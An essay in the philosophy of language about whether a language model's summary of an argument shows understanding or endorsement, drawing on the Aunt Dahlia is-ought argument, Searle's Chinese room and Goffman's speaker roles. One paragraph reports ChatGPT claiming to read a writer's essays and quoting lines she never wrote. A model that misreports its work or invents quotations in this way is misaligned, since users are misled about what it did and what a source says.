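# Whether a language model that summarises an argument understands or endorses it

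## What it would mean to endorse or understand an argument

A large language model can summarise the central argument of a philosophy paper within seconds, usually in clear and confident prose. When a student writes such a summary, a teacher takes it as evidence that the student has followed the argument, and sometimes as a hint of whether the student agrees. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model's summary is evidence of the same things. Some of the dispute concerns how the systems work, but Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a good part of it comes from people using words like "understanding" in different senses.

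### The Aunt Dahlia argument

A short argument from moral philosophy helps to keep the senses apart. Its characters come from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Both premises seem purely descriptive. The belief premise is about what a certain woman thinks, and the truth premise is about whether she is right. Yet the conclusion is that Bertie has a moral duty, so the argument appears to derive an "ought" from two statements about what is the case.

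That would matter because of a principle that later philosophers drew from David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how one could follow from the other. Arthur Prior attacked the principle in 1960 with examples that Singer (2015) discusses in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*. From "tea-drinking is common in England", for instance, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden replies that the "ought" in such cases is vacuous, meaning that one can replace it with another expression of the same grammatical kind and the inference stays valid. It would follow just as well that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders want to be shot. The Aunt Dahlia argument escapes this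 objection, because its conclusion no longer follows if "ought to" is replaced with "wants to".

The example very probably comes from Mark Nelson, who published an argument of this type in the journal *Argumentation* in 1995. Toomas Karmo had published a similar argument in 1988, about a speaker named Alfie, and credited it to Danny Mond. Nelson (2007) notes in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* that the 1995 argument arose independently. In recent AI research, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the Aunt Dahlia wording in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* as an example from their collection of hand-rated arguments and critiques.

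Suppose that someone gives a model the argument and asks for a summary in two sentences. An invented but ordinary reply would be:

> The author argues that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. In the author's example, the premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that she is right about everything. Neither premise makes a moral claim of its own, but together they imply that he ought to marry her.

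This is a good summary. It is highly faithful, meaning that it matches its source, whether or not the source is right. It is also a report, because the phrases "the author argues" and "the author concludes" attribute the view to someone else, and whoever writes them can still think the view is nonsense. What has the reader learned about the producer of these two sentences?

### What there is to endorse

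To endorse a claim or an argument is to commit oneself to it in speech, to believe it, or both. A person can do one without the other, since liars commit themselves to claims they do not believe, and many people believe things they would never say aloud.

A person who endorses an argument may also accept its conclusion, its premises, or only the inference, which is the claim that the premises would establish the conclusion if they were true. Someone can defend the Aunt Dahlia argument in a seminar without thinking that she is infallible or that Bertie should marry Madeline. The defender endorses the inference, adds that the premises have no moral content, and concludes from these two points that an "ought" can follow from an "is". So asking whether a model "agrees with the argument" is ambiguous unless the user specifies which of these claims they mean.

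Accepting the inference may commit a person to very little. *Is/Ought Fallacy* (2018), a reference-book chapter, reports some philosophers' view that inferences of this kind could be valid without warranting anyone's moral beliefs, because nobody in real life would be warranted in believing the premises. For example, to be warranted in believing that Aunt Dahlia never errs, a person would have to know already that she is right about Bertie, unless there were some independent proof.

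Accepting a premise can commit a person to more than they had in mind. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, sets out Karmo's point about Alfie: if Alfie has in fact made some moral claim, anyone who accepts that everything Alfie says is true takes on a moral commitment, knowingly or not. Similarly, if Aunt Dahlia says that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, someone who declares that Aunt Dahlia is right about everything is committed to that claim, even if they have never heard of Madeline. It would be odd to say that they believe it, so a person can be committed to a claim they don't believe without lying.

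### What there is to understand

Understanding the Aunt Dahlia argument takes more than understanding its sentences, which requires little beyond ordinary English. A reader must also grasp how the author intends the premises to support the conclusion, well enough to use, vary and test the argument. Such a reader knows that the conclusion no longer follows if "most" replaces "all", and that the same reasoning would oblige Bertie to marry a different woman if Aunt Dahlia had favoured her instead. The reader also has some idea where the argument is weak.

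The collection by Cooper and colleagues contains two similar-looking objections to the same argument. The first is that the belief premise already contains an "ought". The second is that the truth premise is a moral claim in disguise, because the argument works only if that premise means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the researchers rated the first objection between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second between 0.95 and 1. The difference makes sense, because reporting that someone believes in a duty does not imply that the duty exists; an atheist can accurately report what the Pope believes. But the sentences in both objections are easy, and a reader who understood only the sentences could well accept the bad objection, as the model Claude Opus 4 did.

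Karmo reaches the same diagnosis more systematically, in an argument that Maitzen lays out in order to attack it. A sentence is ethical, in Karmo's sense, if it is true on one moral standard and false on another while all the other facts stay the same. If a valid argument has true premises and an ethical conclusion, switching to a standard on which the conclusion is false must also make at least one premise false, because the premises entail the conclusion. That premise was therefore already ethical. In Aunt Dahlia's case, switching to a standard on which Bertie may stay single doesn't change what she believes, so the belief premise is still true. But one of her beliefs is now false, which makes the truth premise false.

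Maitzen finds Karmo's test peculiar. Under it, "Capital punishment is morally wrong, and Montreal is south of New York" does not count as an ethical sentence, because the geography makes it false on every ethical standard. Maitzen's main objection is a rival derivation: some ethical sentences are true; either none of them is true or it is wrong to torture babies for fun; therefore, it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Maitzen holds that both premises are non-ethical and that the argument may well be sound, and concludes that Karmo's test sorts sentences badly.

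Knowing the history of this dispute is part of understanding the subject, which is different from understanding the argument. A logic student can handle the Aunt Dahlia argument without having heard of Hume, while a historian of ethics might know who answered whom and still attack the wrong premise. The dispute continues in the abstract of a July conference talk, where Pigden (2026) replies to Nelson with a dilemma about truth. If truth is transparent, so that to call a belief true is simply to claim what the believer believes, then the argument is valid, but its premises already use the word "ought" as well as mentioning it. If instead one can call a quoted sentence true without officially knowing what it means, then the argument is invalid without a further premise, and that premise contains a substantive "ought" of its own.

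### Four producers of one summary

Pigden, who understands the argument thoroughly but rejects it, could have written the two-sentence summary above, because a critic has good reason to state an argument fairly before replying. Nelson, a convinced expert, could have written it too. Nelson understands the argument and endorses the inference and the larger conclusion, though not the marriage.

A layman might produce nearly the same words because a philosopher he trusts has told him that the gap is closed. He believes it, but he would have to ask the philosopher what happens if Aunt Dahlia is right only most of the time, so he endorses the argument without understanding it. A photocopier can reproduce both sentences of the summary exactly without understanding or endorsing anything.

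A reader who has only the two sentences cannot tell which of these producers they came from. A photocopier given the full paper would return the full paper, whereas anything that summarises it has to drop some sentences and reword the gist of others. This requires sensitivity to something in the text, though it is hard to say how much, since the layman manages it by borrowing his friend's phrases. Decent rewording therefore rules out the photocopier, but the model may resemble any of the three people, or none of them very closely.

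### How a model comes to write a summary

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers train it on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and for any stretch of text the network computes

P(next token | all the tokens so far),

a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually followed in a huge body of human writing, often trillions of words. To produce text, the system chooses a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence.

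When a user asks for a summary, the model's context includes both the request and the source text. A mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the context, so each new word of the summary can depend on the words of the source. It can also depend on whatever the weights retain from training. For an old debate, such as the one about "is" and "ought", there is a lot of writing to train on.

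The product of this stage, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample requests with suitable answers, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Users then interact with a persona, the character a model presents in a conversation, which by default is a polite and even-handed assistant. A user can change the persona with a one-sentence request, such as asking the model to play Aunt Dahlia, and it may then insist that Bertie marry Madeline at once. The neutral tone of "the author argues" may therefore be due more to post-training than to the model having, or lacking, a view about Hume.

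Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot understand because it only predicts tokens. Post-training optimises a model for other things besides prediction, and in any case the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system can do. They are equally wary of inferring competence from performance. A model may succeed at a task because its training data contained something similar, or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with right answers. Small changes to an argument can therefore help to test understanding. A system that had merely absorbed the standard summary of the Aunt Dahlia argument could easily repeat it, wrongly, when the truth premise has "most" instead of "all".

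### What "the model" refers to

In "the model endorses the argument", the term "the model" is ambiguous. It may refer to the trained weights, which stay the same across conversations and can serve many at once. It may refer to one running conversation, with its own context, including details that only its user supplied. Or it may refer to the persona.

Suppose one user asks a model to speak as Aunt Dahlia, who insists that Bertie marry, and another asks it to speak as Bertie, who begs to be excused. The same weights produce both personas, so the weights can hardly be what endorses the marriage, if anything does. Understanding seems different. If a model has the capacity to vary and test an argument, that capacity must depend largely on the trained weights, even though it shows only in a conversation. Whether the weights, the persona or the conversation could hold beliefs is a further question.

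All of this assumes that the words of the summary are about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a technical term that has little to do with doing things on purpose. Aunt Dahlia's belief has it, since her belief is about Bertie. A reader's thought about Bertie has it too, even though Bertie never existed. Intentionality is original if a thing has it in its own right, and derived if the thing gets it from a mind or a practice. Human thoughts are the usual example of original intentionality. The printed name "Bertie" has derived intentionality, because the ink is about Bertie only through people's use of that name for him. The same is true of a photocopy of the name, and a model's summary might be like the photocopy in this respect. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg holds roughly this view. She thinks a model's outputs get their meaning through their links to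 the community of human speakers, while the model itself has no original intentionality. The two sentences about Bertie would then mean just what they seem to mean, without the model having Bertie in mind.

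## Whether the words of a summary mean anything

The best-known argument against original intentionality in computers is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Some philosophers now go further and argue that a model's words have no meaning of any kind. If they are right, a model's summary contains no claims, and there is little point in asking whether the model endorses it.

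### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer that he did not, although the story never mentions this, and the program would give the same answer. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story.

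Searle tested the claim by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which symbols to pass back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, because it holds background information about restaurants. They call the second batch a story and the third batch questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers.

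Eventually his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his English answers about English stories. Yet he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this into two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. But Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

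According to the systems reply, the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the symbol for "hamburger" meant. Several critics think this answer fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who had memorised the program would be something like two persons in one head, and that we could not infer from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese that the other person did not understand it. A model's persona is a natural candidate for such a second person, and the encyclopedia gives ChatGPT as an example of a virtual agent of this kind.

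Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to shuffle. Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only one kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, the kind that runs through a man who doesn't understand the symbols, and that some other kind might give them meaning.

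Language models differ from Schank's program because they run on learned weights instead of handwritten rules. Andy Clark thought Searle was right about programs like Schank's and wrong about neural networks. But a person with enough paper and time could do a language model's arithmetic by hand, so if Searle's thought experiment works at all, it seems to apply to language models too.

The Chinese room argument targets original intentionality. Suppose that the people outside pass in a Chinese translation of a paper on the Aunt Dahlia argument and ask for a summary, and the man passes back two sentences. A Chinese philosopher can read them, compare them with the paper and find a mistake, even though the man doesn't understand Chinese. Searle would not object, because he thought that people extend their own intentionality to their tools, and that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have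 lies in the minds of its programmers and users. His argument is therefore compatible with the summary having derived meaning.

It was easy to trace such meaning in Schank's program because the programmers had built in the connections between the symbols and restaurants, but it is harder with a chatbot. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that engineers design the system but not the form and content of its output. When ChatGPT writes "those pieces", for example, no designer has decided what the phrase should refer to.

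### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, conclude that there is no such meaning to find. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models lack those intentions and attitudes.
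3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with sentences that can be read in several ways. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," thinking it is a flying mammal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she has said something false, and they think this is because she meant the animal. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not with people in general.

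They generalise from these cases. Marks on paper have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks would mean something else in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions determine what the marks mean in English, but something must also determine that the speaker is using English, and which variety. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. So a speaker needs some beliefs about what her words mean, some intention to express a particular claim, and some beliefs about how others will take it.

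Small children talk without thinking about conventions, so the premise would fail if these attitudes had to be conscious thoughts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow them to be implicit. Sita has two concepts, one for each sort of bat. Her intention to speak about the animal amounts to the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains her words.

The argument for the second premise is based on how language models work. Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens based on how often strings of characters occur, whether or not they mean anything, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the club. The same type of network can process brain scans or protein sequences, and nothing in its vectors, the lists of numbers on which it computes, marks them as language. Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any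 implicit beliefs a model had would be about which tokens tend to follow which. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls facts about the subway, whereas a model picks a likely next token, partly at random.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. A model starts with the same vector for every occurrence of a token, but attention then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes "racket" in one direction when it appears near "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it appears near "din" and "awful". They also cite experiments in which such networks encoded fine distinctions of word sense. So a model can have different internal states for the two sorts of bat, and those states help to explain what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give Sita's two concepts a similar role. They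 can still object that the adjusted vectors are open to many interpretations, but that worry is much more general, and one could also raise it about the firing of Sita's neurons unless something further ties those neurons to bats.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would read it as a sentence while knowing that it was not one. They call the result ersatz meaning, which a reader assigns by pretending that a competent speaker produced the marks. Fintan Mallory similarly calls chatbot outputs literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. On either view, a reader can learn what a paper argues from a model's summary, but does so through a useful pretence.

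### Words that refer through a practice

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history in a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, two defenders of meaning in language models. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she has referred to him. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, she can do this because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. A model also picks up names from people's writing, so it should be able to refer to Peano in the same way. Similarly, a model that writes "Hume" in a summary could refer to Hume without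 having met him, as a student does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that picking up a word is not enough. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, required that a person who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words. The aardvark case seems to show only that deciding to use a name differently can stop a speaker from referring to its original bearer. It does not obviously show that speakers who have made no such decision need a further intention to refer to that bearer.

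Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not require the intention. In their 2021 account, a name in an AI system denotes the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of the information a model received under that name, the model would be referring to him even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

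This objection is much weaker for a summary. Training texts must mention Admiral Nelson and Nelson Mandela far more often than the philosopher Mark Nelson. But when a model summarises a paper by Mark Nelson, the word "Nelson" in its summary depends, through attention, on the word "Nelson" in that paper. The word would therefore refer to the right Nelson on a causal account that included the context as well as the training data.

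Other philosophers look for meaning inside the system. According to conceptual-role accounts, a word gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied this idea to language models, and it works best for logical words. Roughly, a speaker means "and" by "and" if they are ready to infer a conjunction from its two claims, and either claim from the conjunction. The Aunt Dahlia argument depends heavily on such words. On a conceptual-role account, a model means all by "all" if it uses the word as its logical role requires and uses "most" differently.

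Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the same pattern fits an AND gate, an electrical component whose output is on only if both inputs are on. They conclude that a word that fits the pattern expresses conjunction only if the phrases on either side of it already express propositions, and they think they have shown that a model's phrases do not. This answer depends on their main argument. If "Aunt Dahlia" and "Madeline" get their meaning from a practice, the logical role of "all" and "and" could supply the rest of the meaning.

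### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. In a more recent book, Cappelen and Dever reject the third and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for machines.

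Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence largely from slips. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead, has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz even if everybody could see what had happened. The speaker didn't intend to talk about rats, but "rats" kept its ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić also imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for a child at school but sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then gives a patient a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

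Cases like Sita's bat cannot settle which side is right, because Stone and Stojnić can agree that Sita spoke of the animal. In their view, she used the animal word because her mental vocabulary supplied it rather than the other "bat", whatever she intended. Usually the word that a speaker's vocabulary supplies is also the one they intended. In a slip the two differ, and what the speaker said seems to depend on the word supplied. An opponent cannot easily explain this by the speaker's general intention to speak English, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves insist that a general intention is not enough and that many sentences need a specific one.

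Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić, because "she" has no fixed reference. They argue that rules of discourse determine what it refers to. Hearers find their example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" defective, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If hearers simply worked out what the speaker intended, they would immediately take "her" to mean Thatcher, since that reading makes sense. Instead, the parallel between the two clauses seems to make "her" refer to Reagan. Stone and Stojnić claim that rules of this kind determine the meaning of context-dependent expressions generally, which is a large claim and still a minority view.

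Slips are also an imperfect parallel for machines. The doctor meant the message for someone, and the quiz contestant has a lifetime of intentional speech behind them. Such cases show that a sentence can have a meaning its speaker did not intend on that occasion, but not that it can have meaning when its producer never intends anything. To extend the point to machines, Stone and Stojnić appeal to causal history. A wave that carves "Spain" into the sand has not produced a word, because nothing connects the marks to earlier uses of "Spain". A model selects from words it has absorbed from human texts, so its "Spain" belongs to the same chain of uses as everyone else's. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves count as moves although the program has no intention of following the rules.

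J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) distinguishes the phonetic act of making noises, the phatic act of uttering words that belong to a vocabulary and conform to a grammar, and the rhetic act of using those words with a more or less definite sense and reference. Someone who reads a Latin sentence aloud without knowing any Latin performs a phatic act but not a rhetic one. The sentence is still Latin, and a classicist who hears it can say whether it is true. One can argue that a model performs phatic acts in writing, and that its words need nothing more to have their dictionary meaning.

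The weak point is Austin's requirement that the speaker utter the words *as* belonging to the vocabulary. A monkey that makes a noise just like "go" does not meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say the model doesn't either, since in their view nothing in it identifies its numbers as language. But a defender can point to the selection that Stone and Stojnić describe, which the monkey lacks. Austin used indirect speech, such as "He said that the cat was on the mat", to report rhetic acts, and most sentences in a summary have that form. "The author argues that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises" describes a rhetic act of the author's, but whoever or whatever produces that sentence need not have performed a rhetic act, just as the person reading out the Latin has not.

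### Libraries and new names

A library contains meaningful text but has no opinions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops the idea that language models are similar technologies, which pass on what people have written, and calls this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, which Lederman and Mahowald call basic reference. The same word in a later printing refers to him derivatively, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. Nobody needs to supervise the copying. If a page bearing his name fell out of the book and drifted into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name on the copies would still refer to him.

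Models mostly write new sentences, however, rather than copying existing ones. To see how a new sentence could inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with very simple programs. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be an accident, like one formed by wind in sand, because nothing holds the words together. A second program takes a human sentence and replaces its names with other names. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. Its words and the structure that binds them come from different sources, both human.

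Grammar alone is too weak a link to the training text to give a model's sentences meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's sentences also inherit intelligibility from that text. As a rough test, they ask what would happen if the training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very likely produce gibberish.

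Newly coined names are a problem for this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. They expected models to be able to do this but had not measured how reliably they do it.

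A defender of the library view can look for another person whose intentions supply the reference. The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it, but models without that training seem to write meaningfully too. If the developers' purposes supplied it, the same model would write meaningful text for a team that built it as a chatbot and meaningless text for a team that built it only to measure the probability of sentences. The user who asked for the invented name is a better candidate, but the answer would seem just as meaningful if a random generator had produced the request. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, but readers can also interpret words in the sand.

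They therefore take seriously the simpler explanation that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should count new names as some evidence that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić resist this inference with a human example. Suppose a friend plays the same game with the revolutionary Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre's life. The text is still about Robespierre, so the facts in the description fixed the reference, not the friend's intention.

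Summaries often contain newly coined terms. A model might call Nelson's example "the Infallible Aunt argument", a label that does not appear in the paper or, perhaps, anywhere else. The problem of what the label means seems mild here, because it consists of existing words, it appears next to a description of the argument, and a reader who has the paper can check what it refers to. We can explain how the label works without crediting the model with an intention, although an interpretationist might find it easiest to include one.

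### Copying and paraphrasing

A summary of a text in the context is close to the best case for the library view. A model's words inherit whatever meaning they have from an enormous mixture of writing, but in a summary they also depend on one particular text by someone who meant it. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier didn't change the text. They add that a sufficiently careless handwritten copy would lose that meaning. Summarising changes nearly every sentence, so it might seem closer to careless copying than to photocopying.

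Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further reason for doubt. If a community's language had the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and its writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on those writings would give the same weights and outputs as training on ours. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier would also treat a page of the other language the same way as a page of English, and they still count its copies as meaningful. They can reply that a copier has no need to respond to meaning because it changes nothing, whereas a system that rewords a text does need to. Yet if the other community writes just as we do, it presumably also accepts the same pairs of sentences as paraphrases. A model that had learned those pairs would then preserve meaning in both languages, even though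 nothing in the model determined which of the two it was writing.

Stone and Stojnić consider a deliberately mindless program that finds relevant passages and joins them with simple paraphrasing. They hold that its output is meaningful English because both the retrieved passages and the substituted words have the right kind of history. The same reasoning applies to a model's summary. If the summary contains the word "infallible" and the paper doesn't, the word gets its meaning from the wider practice of using English, and the person it describes, Aunt Dahlia, comes from the paper.

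A summary can have meaning without meaning the same as the paper. An exact copy keeps the original's meaning, but a paraphrase can change it. Suppose the summary gives Nelson's second premise as "most of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true". The sentence is good English but misstates the premise. If a derived sentence had meaning only as long as the process preserved the source's meaning, this one would be meaningless, and a meaningless sentence can't be an inaccurate account of the premise. The library view handles the case better because it allows a derived sentence to be false.

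A summary can be read as ordinary English even when it doesn't preserve the meaning of any source, as in an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025 and that Stone and Stojnić analyse. Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to some of her essays. It praised them, told her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays, so it had no source text whose meaning it could preserve. Guinzburg could tell that the quotations were false, which required her to take the words in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that she assigned them that sense by pretending, and that the falsehood lay in her interpretation. The difference matters little to someone checking a summary against a paper, because on either account they read the sentences as ordinary English and compare them with the source.

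Derived meaning is therefore enough to make a summary accurate or inaccurate, but not enough to commit anyone to what the summary says. A photocopier that copies a letter full of lies has not lied. Stone and Stojnić hold that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is meaningful and true, but they leave open whether Claude has said or asserted anything. If a summary misstates Nelson's premise, a reader can confirm the mistake by checking the paper, without knowing whether there is a speaker who ought to retract it.

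## Whose words and whose ideas a summary contains

When a lecturer misstates Nelson's premise, the lecturer clearly ought to correct it. It is less clear who should correct a mistake when someone reads out a text that a colleague wrote on behalf of their employer, because "the speaker" could mean the reader, the colleague or the employer. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave these roles separate names, which also help describe text that people produce using a language model.

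### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) divides the speaker into an animator, an author and a principal. The animator produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. In casual talk, one person usually fills all three roles. For example, someone who remarks that it has started to rain produces the words, chooses them and is committed to their being true.

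Goffman notes that a simultaneous interpreter often translates a speech that somebody else wrote for the person delivering it. The interpreter is then the animator of the translation, the speaker is the principal, and the speechwriter is the author. These roles overlap, because the interpreter chose the words of the translation and so is partly its author. A press secretary animates a statement and often writes it too, but the government is its principal. When a ghostwriter writes a footballer's memoir, the ghostwriter is the author and the footballer is the principal. Barristers choose their arguments as well as their words, but they are putting a client's case, and nobody in court takes the speech as a statement of their personal beliefs.

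Two of these roles each combine two things that can occur separately. One is Goffman's principal, who is both someone whose beliefs the words express and someone whom the words commit. If a press secretary denies a scandal that the whole cabinet knows about, the government is committed to the denial even though none of its members believe it. Goffman also stresses that a principal acts in some social capacity, which is why people on committees talk of changing hats. Being a principal is therefore closer to endorsing a claim in speech than to believing it.

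The author's role combines ideas with wording. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates them by asking who originated a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, and it allows "both" as an answer to each question. The person who originated an idea may have no role in a text that uses it. For example, Karmo credited the argument about Alfie to Danny Mond, but Karmo is the author and principal of the published paper.

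### Five uses of a model

The table shows the roles at the moment the model returns its text. Anyone who then posts the text or reads it aloud also becomes an animator.

| Use of the model | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | The model | The person, apart from small repairs | The person |
| Writing up a person's notes | The model | Shared: the person for the ideas, the model for most of the wording | The person, once they adopt the text |
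| Summarising a named author | The model | Shared: the named author for the argument, the model for the wording and selection | The named author for the argument; for the claim that the author argues this, disputed |
| Writing a persuasive essay to order | The model | Mostly the model, within the person's brief | Empty until someone adopts the essay |
| Giving its own view when asked | The model | The model, under the influence of its training | Apparently the model, but disputed |

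The model is the animator in every row, but we learn very little from this because Goffman allows a speaker to share that role with a loudspeaker. The author's role is more often shared than empty. Even when correcting grammar, the model can add content, for example by changing "may follow" to "follows". The user's share also varies, since someone who dictates a full page of notes contributes far more than someone who types a title.

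Sometimes no one fills the principal's role. A pupil assigned the pro-marriage side in a school debate, for example, may argue well for it without anyone being committed to that position. An essay written to order likewise has no principal until someone puts it forward as their own. When a model gives "its own view", the word "I" implies a principal, but whether there is one depends on whether a model can assert or believe things. The company behind the model might be the principal if it speaks through the model as it does through a spokesperson, in which case the reply would be a proxy assertion.

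A summary needs two entries because it contains two claims. "Nelson argues that an 'ought' can follow from an 'is'" attributes one claim to Nelson, who is its principal. The sentence also makes a claim about Nelson, which would be false if the paper argued something else. Nelson can't be the principal of this second claim, since Nelson may never have seen the summary. When a person writes the sentence, that person is the second claim's principal.

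### How language marks a report

Writers usually mark a report with a verb of speech or thought followed by "that". The clause after "that" belongs to the reported position, so the writer can add "but this is a mistake" without self-contradiction. Goffman describes this as embedding another speaker in one's own utterance, and calls the shift from speaking for oneself to reporting someone else a change of footing.

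A writer who reports a claim with "shows", "proves" or "points out" is committed to its truth, because nobody can show what is false, while "argues", "claims" and "maintains" leave open whether it is true. A writer can say "Nelson argues that the gap is closed, but it isn't" without contradiction, but not "Nelson shows that the gap is closed, but it isn't". Other wording commits the writer to the claim being false, as when a critic writes that Nelson "wrongly assumes" something.

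Part of a sentence that reports someone's argument can also read as the summary writer's own claim. In "Nelson argues that the two premises, which contain no moral claim, entail a moral conclusion", most readers will take the words between the commas as the writer's own remark. Calling the argument "Nelson's proof" has a similar effect because it implies that the argument succeeds, even if the verb that follows is cautious.

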